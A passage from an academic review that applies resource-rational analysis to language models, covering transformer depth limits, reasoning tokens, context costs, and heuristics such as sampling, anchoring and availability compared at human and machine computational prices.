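Here h_j is the state of token j after the previous layer, v turns that state into the information token j passes on, and w_ij is the attention weight, which sets how much token i draws on token j. The attention weights for each token i add up to one. The function f combines the result with token i's own state. Real networks do this several times in parallel within a layer, with different weights.

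All the tokens in a layer update at the same time, so an update that depends on another has to wait for the next layer. A network with 61 layers can therefore do at most 61 dependent updates in sequence before its output. As *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts it, longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper.

A card puzzle shows when this matters. Five cards lie in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a list of 128 rearrangements, such as "swap the first two and the last two". The sequence of rearrangements matters, and someone applying them one at a time needs 128 steps. It is faster to merge neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, so that 128 become 64, then 32, and so on. This takes seven rounds, and all the merging in a round can happen in parallel. But a list of 256 needs eight rounds, and the number of rounds keeps growing with the list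 while the number of layers stays the same.

Computer scientists make this point precise by treating a forward pass as a circuit of simple gates. The relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate can read any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether more than half its inputs are on). In earlier work, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the input's length. Most complexity theorists believe, though no one has proved, that several ordinary problems lie outside TC⁰, including checking whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, and simulating any finite-state automaton,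 a device that reads symbols one at a time and keeps track of which of a few states it is in.

Counting is in TC⁰ because circuits with majority gates can do it in a few layers. GPT-4's trouble counting lists of 29 letters therefore cannot be due simply to too little depth. A transformer could in principle count the letters in one pass, so either training had not produced weights that did so reliably, or the bias toward the more common answer was too strong.

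The same caution applies to the card puzzle. Seven rounds fit easily within 61 layers, so a network of R1's depth could probably handle 128 rearrangements in one pass if its weights implemented the merging method. The theorems concern inputs that grow until they are too long for any fixed depth. On inputs of ordinary length, a network may be limited by what it has learned to do in its layers long before it is limited by their number. An analyst defining H therefore has to decide whether to include every procedure the architecture could run or only those that training could plausibly find.

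### How reasoning tokens buy more steps

When a model writes a token and reads it back in, the next pass can start from the result of the last one. Merrill and Sabharwal describe each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, because it substitutes for the loops that a transformer lacks. A model can solve the card puzzle this way by writing the current order after each rearrangement, so each line takes only one simple update.

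They worked out how much power this adds for an input of length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems solvable with memory in proportion to log n |
| In proportion to n | At least everything a finite-state automaton can do |
| Up to some power of n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of n |

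The tokens in the second row may add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few tokens would help. The gain in the third row depends on the unproved belief about TC⁰ mentioned above.

The positive results come from a construction in which the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on its tapes. The transformer carries out one machine step per token, so t tokens are enough for at least t steps of ordinary serial computation. Conversely, for an input of length n, an ordinary program can reproduce the transformer's t-token computation in roughly t² + n² steps, ignoring smaller factors. The terms are squared because each pass may look back over everything before it.

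These results show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. The construction also relies on an idealized form of attention and a small change to the usual design, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. Li and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2024 for transformers with finite precision. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes it, intermediate tokens let a network with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

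He and colleagues asked what a trained transformer can still do when its reasoning is removed. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that, however a transformer was trained, it cannot beat this ceiling once its reasoning is erased or replaced with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning.

To test this, they trained small transformers, most with four layers, on problems of the same kind as the card puzzle. One version uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Networks that learned to write the running result after every rearrangement solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements, and fell to chance when the researchers erased the written results. Networks that learned to answer directly did well on short lists, but their accuracy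 dropped sharply at a length that increased with the number of layers. Networks that wrote only some of the steps also failed to solve the task.

He and colleagues then tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the reasoning lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens was as bad as erasing it. The evidence is less clear here, because no one knows the ceiling for these problems. The researchers point out that the drop in accuracy could come from the missing computation or from the way the model reads its altered text. A model that has always answered after a long chain of reasoning may do badly without one, even on a problem it could have learned to solve in a single pass.

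Reasoning tokens are therefore a fairly literal price for serial computation, though a token adds serial computation only if its content depends on the tokens before it. Other researchers have found that meaningless filler tokens can reproduce some of the gains from reasoning. This fits the theory if the tasks needed more parallel computation, because filler gives the network extra positions to work with at once. Filler would not help with the card puzzle when the puzzle is too long to solve in one pass.

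The link between steps is also narrow. Each layer of the next pass can read the hidden states of earlier tokens from the layers below it, but the last layer's result can reach another full pass only through the choice of token. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits. A person who pauses halfway through a calculation is similarly limited by a small working memory, but between sentences of thought rather than at every token. Subgoals could therefore be useful to both, even though the model can hold a whole book in its context.

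### What a long context costs

A large context window looks like free memory from the outside. It has two running costs, one in computation and the other in storage.

The computation comes from attention, which compares each token with itself and every earlier token. A text of n tokens therefore requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons each time the network applies attention. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000, so a hundred times as much text needs about ten thousand times as many comparisons. Many of these can run in parallel while the model reads a prompt. Comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones reduces the total, at the risk of missing relevant information.

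To avoid repeating work, the software saves two lists of numbers per layer for each token: a key, which is compared with later tokens, and a value, which holds the information they use. Suppose a network has 60 layers, each list holds 1,000 numbers and each number takes two bytes. Every token then adds 240 kilobytes, and a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 24 gigabytes of fast memory for a single user. The model must read all of it again to generate each new token. Reasoning tokens are saved too, so the 10,000th token of a long chain of reasoning takes more memory and computation than the first.

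Having text in the context window doesn't guarantee that the model will use it properly. Attention weights add up to one, so a token that attends evenly to 100,000 others gives each one hundred-thousandth of its attention. Merrill and Sabharwal assume numerical precision that increases with sequence length, just enough to keep track of positions and sums. Actual networks have fixed precision and do better when they can concentrate on a few relevant tokens, which they first have to find. GPT-4 had all 29 letters in its context when it miscounted them. When He and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a model's reasoning, the model could do little with them, even though every token was still there.

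A resource-rational analysis would be misleading if it treated a language model's 128,000-token context window as freely available memory. A better measure is the probability that the model retrieves what it needs, tested at the relevant context length and on the relevant kind of question. A familiar explanation for human shortcuts is that people lose items from working memory. Text stays in a language model's context window, but the model may fail to use it. That unreliability could produce a heuristic that ignores information, even if ignoring it saves no effort.

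### Three things called cost

Calling a computation "costly" for a language model could mean that it runs up against a capacity limit, that each additional unit of a resource it uses is penalized, or that it adds to the operator's bill. These three things have different effects on what the model learns.

A capacity limit sets the maximum amount of a resource that a model can use, with no penalty for using all of it. The number of layers, the number of weights and the length of the context window are all capacity limits. Pretraining imposes only limits of this kind, so it does not favor an easy method over a laborious one if both fit in the network and predict equally well.

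Limited capacity can still produce shortcuts, because many skills have to fit in the same weights. Suppose a network has room for only one of two procedures. Careful arithmetic reduces the penalty by 3 on one token in 10,000, while a better choice of common words reduces it by only 0.1, but on one token in 100. Over 10,000 tokens, the arithmetic saves 3 and the word choice saves 10, so training may favor the word choice and leave arithmetic to a rough rule. Griffiths's point about limited computation applies here, but the limit is on room in the network instead of time to think. A different mix of training text could change which procedure the network learns.

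A marginal price rises with each additional unit of computation. The usual example is a length penalty in reinforcement learning, where the developer sets

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus c × (number of reasoning tokens)

The q − c·t rule also applies to how long a model reasons, where q is accuracy, t is the number of reasoning tokens and c is the penalty per token. For example, a model might get 50% of some type of question right by answering at once and 80% right after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If c is 0.0001, reasoning scores 0.70 on average and beats the quick answer, which scores 0.50. If c is 0.0005, reasoning scores 0.30 and the quick answer wins. The two score equally when c is 0.0003. Without a length penalty, reinforcement learning does not reward the model for stopping early.

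A hard maximum on reasoning tokens acts as a capacity limit rather than a marginal price. The model can use tokens up to the maximum without penalty but cannot exceed it, however much further reasoning would help. A penalty on each token gives the model a reason to save tokens even on easy questions, whereas a maximum alone gives it a reason to save them only on questions where it might run out.

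The company running a model pays for chips, electricity and the time users spend waiting, and it pays much more when contexts and answers are long. But the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights responds only to the reward or penalty it receives, which doesn't include these costs. A model could double the company's costs with needlessly long reasoning and still earn full reward. So the company's savings don't explain why a model takes a shortcut, unless someone at the company acted on those savings in a way that affected the model.

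Developers can push a network to save computation in several ways. A developer who wants cheaper answers may add a length penalty, which puts a marginal price on longer answers, or build a smaller network, which sets a capacity limit. The company can also train several models and release the one with the best balance of accuracy and running cost. In that case training did not reward any individual network for saving computation, but the networks selected will tend to be those that use less. This selection resembles evolution more than learning, and it needs variation between models and enough rounds to have much effect on any one heuristic.

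People and models differ especially in λ, the opportunity cost in Equation 3. A person has one brain for every goal, and its energy use rises only slightly during hard thought, so the main drawback of thinking about one goal is the time it takes from the others. An operator with another task can start a second copy of the model without taking thinking time from the first. An opportunity cost arises when the chips are full or a user is waiting, but it falls on the operator first. Someone setting λ for a language model should therefore start from zero and raise it only where the training reward, or selection among models, justifies it.

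## Deriving the strategy that pays best

After describing the problem and assigning each operation a penalty for the resources it uses, the analyst calculates which available procedure gives the greatest benefit minus its total penalty. This third step is simple enough to do by hand for two human habits, anchoring and choosing based on a few imagined outcomes. Repeating each calculation with the penalties that apply to a machine gives a prediction about that machine.

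### Choosing from a few imagined outcomes

A driver on the way to the airport can take a bridge or a tunnel and doesn't know which has less traffic. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would consider every possible state of the traffic, weight each by its probability, and take the route with the best average outcome. A method that takes much less computation is to imagine one state of the traffic, with more likely states coming to mind more often, and take whichever route would be faster in it. Each imagined state is a sample. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done*, asked how many samples are worth taking.

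Suppose that, given everything the driver knows, the bridge is faster with probability 0.7. The driver takes an odd number of samples, k, and follows the majority. Each sample favours the bridge with probability 0.7, so the majority favours it with some probability q that grows with k. The driver's chance of being right is then

accuracy = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

One sample gives q = 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples, all three favour the bridge with probability 0.343 and exactly two do with probability 0.441, so q is 0.784 and accuracy is 0.614. With unlimited samples, the driver would still be right only 70% of the time, because the bridge is sometimes slower.

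Vul and colleagues assume that the agent faces a long series of such choices and wants the most reward per unit of time. Let an action last 1 unit and a sample s units, and let a right choice earn 1 and a wrong one nothing. Then

reward rate = accuracy / (1 + k·s)

The table gives the rate for three cases. In the last column, the samples run in parallel, so any number of them takes as long as one.

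| Samples | Accuracy | Rate, s = 0.1 | Rate, s = 0.01 | Rate, s = 0.1, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.527 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.472 | 0.596 | 0.558 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.423 | 0.605 | 0.577 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 0.382 | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| 9 | 0.660 | 0.348 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| Unlimited | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0.636 |

When a sample takes a tenth as long as an action, one sample is best, because going from one to three makes the driver right about 6% more often but each decision 18% longer. When a sample takes a hundredth as long, seven are best. One sample is best when a sample takes between roughly 3% and 16% as long as an action, and above that range the agent does better to guess without sampling.

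The best number of samples depends on the penalty for mistakes. If a wrong answer loses 1 instead of earning nothing, the best number at s = 0.1 rises from one to five (a rate of 0.180, against 0.145 for one sample), and at s = 0.01 it rises to seventeen. These figures also assume a probability of 0.7, where extra samples help more than usual. They help little near 0.5, where even unlimited samples barely beat guessing, or near 1, where the first sample is almost always right. If every probability between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, accuracy averages 67% with one sample, 70% with three and 75% with unlimited samples, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible gain over guessing. Using this average, Vul and colleagues found one sample to be best whenever an action takes less than ten times as long as a sample, even with errors penalized. They think ratios near ten are reasonable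 for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds, though they call this speculation.

Fixing k in advance wastes samples, since someone who plans to take five can stop if the first three agree. Vul and colleagues also worked out the best thresholds for two rules that stop early. These rules yielded slightly more reward than a fixed k when each sample took little time, but used about the same number of samples on average.

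### Whether people sample

Statisticians who approximate a probability distribution by sampling typically draw hundreds or thousands of samples. Michael Mozer and colleagues therefore objected that someone who uses two samples isn't doing Bayesian inference in any useful sense. The calculation above partly answers this objection. Two or three samples give a very poor estimate of a probability, but picking the better of two options takes much less information than estimating how much better it is.

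The evidence that people do work from few samples comes mostly from how their answers vary. In one experiment, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict a cake's total baking time, given that it had already been in the oven for, say, 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the ideal Bayesian prediction, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of one cake and given its baking time.

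People's answers could also vary because their experience differs, since they have baked different cakes. Vul and colleagues concede that a single round of answers often can't distinguish this explanation from sampling. Repeated guesses give better evidence. When the same person estimates a quantity twice, the errors are partly independent, and more so when more time passes between the guesses. The errors are also more independent in people with less working memory, who presumably have more trouble remembering their first samples. Fixed differences in knowledge would not produce either pattern.

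Sampling also accounts for a habit called probability matching. If one lever wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, always pulling the better one wins 70% of the time. People often pull it on only about 70% of trials, which wins 58% of the time. The table gives the same two figures for one sample.

If matching saves effort, people should do less of it when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this across 25 earlier studies. For each study, they calculated how much money a participant would gain by always choosing the better option instead of matching, and inferred from the actual choices how many samples people seemed to use. These correlated at 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81, on logarithmic scales). The positive correlation fits the theory, but both quantities are calculated from the probability of the better option, which could create some correlation by itself. The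 studies also differed in many other ways. An experiment that changes only the stakes, as the bus experiments did for anchoring, would be stronger evidence.

People don't always sample this sparsely. Vul and colleagues note that graded judgments, such as how similar two things are, seem to draw on many more samples, and that people are often close to ideal at aiming movements and judging sights or sounds. They leave the reason open, but the brain may handle vision and movement with a lot of parallel hardware, so that extra samples there add little delay.

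### When samples run side by side

For a machine, the last column of the table applies. Each decision takes 1.1 time units whatever k is, and the reward rate keeps rising towards 0.636 as k grows. Delay therefore no longer limits the number of samples, but the cost of hardware and energy still does. The best number is nine if each sample costs 0.005 of the value of a right answer, and twenty-one if it costs 0.001. At these costs, an agent should choose the likelier option almost every time, whereas a person would match probabilities.

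The time people take to choose grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, a regularity called the Hick–Hyman law. Vul and colleagues found that the best number of samples grows the same way, which reproduces the law if samples are drawn one after another. An agent that samples in parallel should slow little or not at all as alternatives are added.

A language model complicates this picture because its software literally draws samples, usually picking each token at random according to the probabilities from the forward pass. So if an answer is one token long, a model that says "bridge" 70% of the time is matching. This matching comes from a software setting. Saving computation can't explain it, because the forward pass has already produced the whole distribution and taking the top token would need no further computation. The calculation by Vul and colleagues becomes relevant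 when the answer follows a long chain of reasoning, because an operator can only learn how often the model's reasoning leads to each answer by running it repeatedly. The operator can run those chains at the same time and take the most common answer.

Parallel samples share the errors of the model that produces them. Suppose 70% of the model's samples favour the bridge, but the bridge is faster only 40% of the time. One sample is then right 46% of the time, and a majority vote over thousands of samples is right 40% of the time. Extra samples make an agent follow its beliefs more consistently, so they help only to the extent that those beliefs are accurate.

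Easy storage, like easy parallel work, favors drawing more samples, because some samples can be reused. For example, an agent can use one guess at the general rule behind a category to make many later classifications. If ten decisions share the same samples, the delay per decision falls to a tenth. An agent with a delay of 0.1 per sample should then act as though the delay were 0.01 and draw seven samples instead of one.

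### Anchoring as unfinished adjustment

Vul and colleagues assume that each sample is an exact, independent draw from the agent's beliefs. Producing one such draw can take a lot of computation. Statisticians often use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from any guess and repeatedly proposes a small random change, keeping changes that make the guess more plausible and usually rejecting those that make it much less plausible. After enough steps, the guess no longer depends on where it started. Statisticians normally discard the early steps, called the burn-in period, because they still depend on the starting guess.

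Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) found that decisions based on burn-in can already be reasonably accurate. An agent penalized for taking time may therefore do best to stop early, while its estimate is still biased toward the starting value. This strategy, known as anchoring and adjustment, follows from a standard algorithm and a penalty on time.

A simplified version shows how large the leftover bias should be. Suppose the first guess is off by b, each adjustment leaves a fraction r of the remaining bias, and each adjustment costs c. After t steps the agent has paid, in error and time together,

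total cost = b·r^t + c·t

Early steps remove a lot of bias and later ones very little, but all of them cost the same. The agent should stop when the next bit of adjustment removes only as much bias as it costs. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

b·r^t · ln(1/r) = c, so that the bias left over = c / ln(1/r)

Suppose an agent's first guess is off by 100 and each adjustment leaves 80% of the remaining bias. If the agent could stop partway through a step, it would do best to stop when the bias equals the penalty per step divided by ln(1/0.8), which is 0.223. A penalty of 5 would then leave a bias of about 22, and a penalty of 0.5 would leave about 2.2. Because adjustments come in whole steps, the agent would stop after 7 steps with a bias of 21.0 when the penalty is 5, and after 17 steps with a bias of 2.25 when it is 0.5. If the penalty is more than 20, the agent should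 keep its first guess, because even the first step removes only 20.

The formula for the leftover bias does not contain the distance b, so an agent following it would stop at the same distance from the truth wherever it began. To do that, it would have to know how far off it was, and then it would already know the answer. In the model Lieder and his co-workers use, the agent instead settles on a number of steps that suits the typical problem, which makes the leftover bias proportional to the starting distance. With r = 0.8, seven steps leave 21% of that distance, or 10.5 for an anchor 50 away and 42 for one 200 away. The model therefore predicts that bias grows linearly with the anchor's distance, and more steeply when time is penalized heavily or errors are penalized lightly.

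### The bus experiments in detail

Lieder and colleagues tested both predictions in their experiments on bus departures. Each participant worked through four scenarios in random order, one for each combination of time cost and error cost. Each scenario had its own commuter and route. Participants saw ten past departures, then made five practice predictions of the departure time and twenty more after that, learning the real time after each.

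In the first experiment, which supplied no anchor, people predicted too late a departure when the bus left promptly and too early a departure when it left late. The error grew linearly with the delay's distance from about 7.5 minutes, which the researchers took to be the participants' own anchor. As predicted, this increase was steepest when participants lost points for taking time but not for errors.

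The second experiment gave people an anchor by asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which was three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. People covered almost the same share of the distance from low anchors (29.9%) as from high ones (27.3%), which is consistent with their choosing the number of steps without regard to the particular anchor.

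The size of the anchor's effect fits less well. In Lieder and colleagues' example, the buses are 20 minutes apart, so the two anchors would be too. If people had started at the anchor and moved only 28% of the way to the truth, their predictions should have been about 14 minutes later after the high anchor than after the low one, but they were only 2 minutes later (12.06 against 10.03). The starting points the researchers inferred from the answers, 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, were also much closer together than the anchors.

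Participants seem to have started near their own guesses, which the supplied number shifted slightly. The comparison between the four conditions still holds, since this was true in all of them, but the experiments are weaker evidence that people reach an answer by adjusting away from the supplied number.

### Adjustment at machine prices

Extra hardware can't shorten a chain of adjustments, because each one starts from the result of the last. Suppose an operator runs a thousand copies of the agent for seven steps each, all from the same anchor. Averaging their answers removes the scatter but leaves the bias of 21 that the copies share. Copies that started from different points, some too high and some too low, would do better because their biases would partly cancel. But copies that read the same number in the same question are likely to start from the same place.

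The remaining bias depends on whether the agent's steps are penalized or capped. If each reasoning token carries a penalty, the formula above applies, with c as the penalty for the tokens that one adjustment takes. A forward pass caps the number of steps but doesn't penalize them, so a network with L layers that managed one adjustment per layer would leave a bias of b·r^L. For a 61-layer network like R1, with r = 0.8, an initial bias of 100 would shrink to about 0.0001. Much of the bias would remain only if adjustment were slow. With r = 0.99, for example, 61 steps would leave 54. When errors are penalized more heavily, a bias caused by a cap should stay the same size, while one caused by a penalty on steps should shrink.

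All of this assumes that the agent estimates by adjusting from an anchor. People may do so because they can hold only a few facts in mind at once and must bring in the rest gradually. Epley and Gilovich found that people adjusted less while they were also memorizing a string of eight letters, which fits that idea. A transformer with the relevant facts in its weights and context can, at least in principle, combine many of them in parallel and give the number in the question only as much weight as it deserves. The best procedure for such an agent would not use an anchor. If it anchors anyway, its training on text by people who anchor is a better first guess at the reason than the computation that serial steps take.

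### Why disasters come to mind

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper described both anchoring and the availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the probability of things that come to mind easily. Lieder (2020) argues that both biases come from making good use of limited time. The argument about availability starts from a weakness of making decisions based on samples.

Vul and colleagues illustrate the weakness with Russian roulette. Someone who imagines only one or two outcomes of pulling the trigger will most likely imagine an empty chamber and conclude that the game is safe. Vul and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid this mistake by sampling high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) develops this idea into a model called utility-weighted sampling, in which an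 agent estimates an action's value by simulating outcomes and is more likely to simulate the more extreme ones.

In a made-up example, a gamble pays 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so the agent should refuse it. An agent that simulates nine outcomes in proportion to their real probabilities has a 0.99⁹, or 91%, chance of never drawing the loss, in which case it accepts.

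The agent can instead simulate each outcome with a probability proportional to p × |u|, the outcome's real probability times the size of the gain or loss. That product is 0.99 for the win and 2 for the loss, so on average 2/2.99, or 67%, of the simulations are losses. To keep the estimate unbiased, the agent multiplies the value of each simulated outcome by its real probability divided by its simulated one. A win then counts as 1 × 0.99/0.331 = +2.99 and a loss as −200 × 0.01/0.669 = −2.99. The two are equal in size, so the agent only has to check which comes up more often. With nine simulations it refuses the gamble 86% of the time, compared with 9% for an agent that simulates outcomes at their real probabilities.

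Statisticians call this technique importance sampling. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths explain in slides from 2016, *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, that the problem with small samples is variance, because one rare outcome can greatly change the estimate. An earlier paper, *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, connected the resulting strategy to the simple heuristics that Gigerenzer and others study. The counting rule in the example looks like tallying, which is one of those heuristics.

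The drawback is that the agent imagines disasters far more often than they happen. In the example, two thirds of the futures it imagines are disasters, but only one in a hundred real futures is. The correction adjusts for this when the agent makes its decision, but someone who judges how common an event is by how easily it comes to mind doesn't apply the correction and will greatly overestimate the chance of disaster. The 2018 paper reports that the same model also accounts for biases in memory and in risky choices, whether people learned the odds from experience or read them in a description.

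The slides open with a survey in which 38% of Americans said the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less likely to travel overseas. The figure illustrates over-weighting but is weak evidence for it, because an attack also gives people real information about a threat. The model also has a gap, because an agent must already have some idea which outcomes are extreme before it can simulate them more often. Memory could provide that information if people store dramatic events more strongly as they happen, and *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* does contrast memorable events with routine ones, such as the 1,739th time a gambler lost a dollar.

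A machine that can simulate many outcomes at once has less need to favour the extreme ones. If it simulates the gamble a thousand times, with outcomes drawn at their true probabilities, it will refuse about 97% of the time. But a loss that occurs once in a million cases will almost certainly be missing from a thousand simulations, however large it is. Parallel simulation should therefore reduce the over-weighting of moderately rare events but leave the case for over-weighting very rare ones almost intact. The more simulations the machine can run, the rarer an event should have to be before over-weighting it helps.

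### Looking ahead selectively

Planning multiplies the outcomes to consider, since every move opens up further moves. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway and colleagues (2022) treat planning as a series of decisions about which future situation to consider next and when to stop and act. The best strategy is to consider a situation only when the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the effort of considering it.

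For example, suppose a traveller can take one of three routes. Each is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and checking a route subtracts 1 from the total. Checking all three finds a good route seven times out of eight and returns 7.5 on average, or 4.5 after subtracting the checks. The traveller does better by checking one route, taking it if it is good, and otherwise checking a second. If the second is also bad, the traveller should take the third unseen, because checking it couldn't change the choice. On average, this plan also returns 7.5 but needs only 1.5 checks, leaving 6.0. The calculation produces Simon's satisficing, or settling for the first good option, without assuming it. If the routes differed mainly in what lay at their ends, the traveller should check the ends first.

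Callaway and colleagues found that familiar planning heuristics, such as best-first search, are close to optimal in some conditions and far from it in others. Best-first search always looks further along the path that seems most promising so far. The researchers' task hid the rewards along possible routes until participants clicked on them, so the clicks recorded how people planned. People's planning varied with the conditions and was broadly consistent with the optimal model, and no single heuristic described it. People also departed from the model in systematic ways, which Callaway and colleagues suggest may reflect cognitive limits that the model leaves out.

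Clicking to uncover a number differs from imagining a future, because people can rely partly on the screen instead of memory and must move a hand to click. The task is therefore most informative about the order in which people seek information and when they think they have enough. Silent planning plausibly follows the same rules, but this is an extra assumption.

If the traveller can check all three routes in parallel, doing so takes as long as checking one. When only delay matters, this plan returns 6.5 and beats checking the routes one at a time. Looking further ahead still takes longer, even with parallel checks. If each situation offers three moves, there are 120 positions to consider within four moves and 9,840 within eight. Someone who examines one position at a time has to skip nearly all of them. A machine that examines all positions at the same depth together needs only four rounds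 for the first case and eight for the second, so it can consider every alternative but needs another round for each further move. The number of positions triples with every move, so the machine eventually runs out of hardware and has to become selective as well.

### Predictions for an agent with different prices

The table summarizes these results for an agent that needs few resources for memory and parallel computation but many for serial steps. The summary applies when a penalty on length or a limit on steps constrains the agent, and when training was thorough enough to find the best strategy. The table includes take-the-best for comparison, because that heuristic's main advantage on scarce data doesn't depend on how many resources thinking uses.

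| Heuristic | What justifies it in people | Prediction for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding from one or a few samples | Samples come one after another and each delays the action | Uses many samples and nearly always picks the option it thinks likelier; little slowing when there are more alternatives |
| Anchoring and stopping early | Each adjustment takes time and depends on the one before | Persists if the agent estimates by adjusting, even when many copies share the work; vanishes if it can combine the facts in one pass |
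| Over-weighting extreme outcomes | Only a few outcomes can be simulated before acting | Weakens for moderately rare outcomes; survives for those too rare to turn up in a large batch of simulations |
| Narrow, selective planning | Each future situation takes time to consider | Searches widely at each depth but not far ahead; becomes selective when the hardware is full |
| Take-the-best | Mostly scarce data, with some saving of effort | Appears where data are as scarce as they are for people, unless training has supplied a better prior |

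## Training small networks under known limits

These predictions are hard to check on a finished language model, because outsiders don't know exactly what it was trained on and nobody knows which limits constrained it. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a small network themselves. They choose the environment and the limit, then see which strategy the network learns. By changing one and holding the other fixed, they can also find out which one the strategy depends on.

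### One cue or equal weights

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, used this approach to ask where two human heuristics come from. The heuristics are deciding from a single cue, which is closely related to take-the-best, and tallying, which they call equal weighting. A learner sees four numerical cues about each of two options and has to pick the one that will score higher. In the version for people, the options were aliens competing in a sport on an unknown planet, so participants had no prior idea what the cues meant.

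Each task has ten trials and its own hidden weights, which set how much each cue matters and whether a high value is good or bad. The learner finds out the winner after every trial. Some cues partly duplicate others, and chance affects the results, so even an ideal statistical learner is right only 85% of the time by the tenth trial.

Binz and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers forward from each trial to the next.

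1. It takes in the previous trial's cues and result.
2. It updates the numbers it carries and uses them to estimate the four cue weights, with a measure of uncertainty.
3. It multiplies each estimated weight by the difference between the two options on that cue, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the first option wins.

The researchers trained the network on a long series of tasks, adjusting its connections to improve its predictions across all of them. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. After training, the connections stay fixed, and the network learns each new task only by updating the numbers it carries. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, an advantage of this method is that researchers need not specify in advance what people expect to encounter, because the network can learn this from realistic examples. The tasks in this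 study were artificial, however, so the researchers still chose what the network would encounter.

They imposed the limit through the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = average of −log p(actual winner) + β × description length

Description length is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the network's connections, starting from a default that favours zeros. When β is zero, the network's description length is not limited. When β is larger, a connection is worth keeping only if it improves predictions by more than it adds to the penalty.

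To identify the strategy, Binz and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the estimated weights were. Four equal weights score 0, weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 score 0.31, and a single non-zero weight scores 0.75, the maximum for four cues. They trained networks in three environments, with and without the limit.

| Environment | With the limit (β = 0.01) | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
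| Cues always listed from most to least important | One cue | Leans towards one cue at first, then often weighs several |
| A high value is always good | Equal weights | Close to equal weights at first, then less equal |
| Neither | Weighs several cues, to varying degrees | Weighs several cues, to varying degrees |

The pattern probably arises because the environments differ in how much the network has to learn within a task. When the cues come in order of importance, the network can do fairly well by learning only whether a high value of the top cue is good or bad. When high values are always good, adding up the cues works even before any feedback. When neither holds, no fixed rule beats guessing, so the network has to estimate the weights from the results.

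In the first two environments, the unlimited networks started close to a heuristic and moved away from it within ten trials, as the Bayesian reply to Gigerenzer would predict. The limited networks kept to the heuristic, but only in environments that suited it. In these experiments, a stable heuristic therefore required both the limit and a suitable environment.

Binz and colleagues then gave the same tasks to students at the University of Marburg. When the cues came in order of importance, the one-cue rule best described 23 of 28 participants. When high values were always good, equal weighting best described all 24 participants. Accuracy improved within tasks but not across the 30 tasks, which fits the assumption that participants had acquired their strategies before the experiment.

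The results from the third environment are less clear. Many participants scored close to chance with four cues, so the researchers ran a simpler version with two. In that version, the limited network described 22 of 27 participants best, but the researchers had fitted β to people's choices. A good fit therefore shows that people choose as if description length were limited, and other limits might produce the same choices.

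Related work has applied the approach to other tasks. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it to study how people divide their choices between options they know to be good and options they know little about. In *Bounded Ecologically Rational Meta-learned Inference Explains Human Category Learning*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues combine a limit with an environment to study how people learn to sort things into categories.

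### Memorizing or generalizing

Language models can learn a task from examples in the context window without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do this and tried to predict which strategy the networks would use. They assumed that networks have a built-in bias towards simple solutions and inferred its strength from the networks' behaviour, whereas Binz and colleagues set a complexity penalty themselves.

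In one task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a transformer on balls drawn from D urns, each with its own mix of eight types of ball. Each training sequence comes from one urn, with each ball put back after it is drawn, and the transformer predicts the next ball. They compared its predictions with those of two ideal strategies. The memorizing strategy infers which of the D training urns the balls are probably coming from and uses that urn's mix. The generalizing strategy counts the balls drawn so far and predicts each type in proportion to its count, with a small allowance for types not yet drawn.

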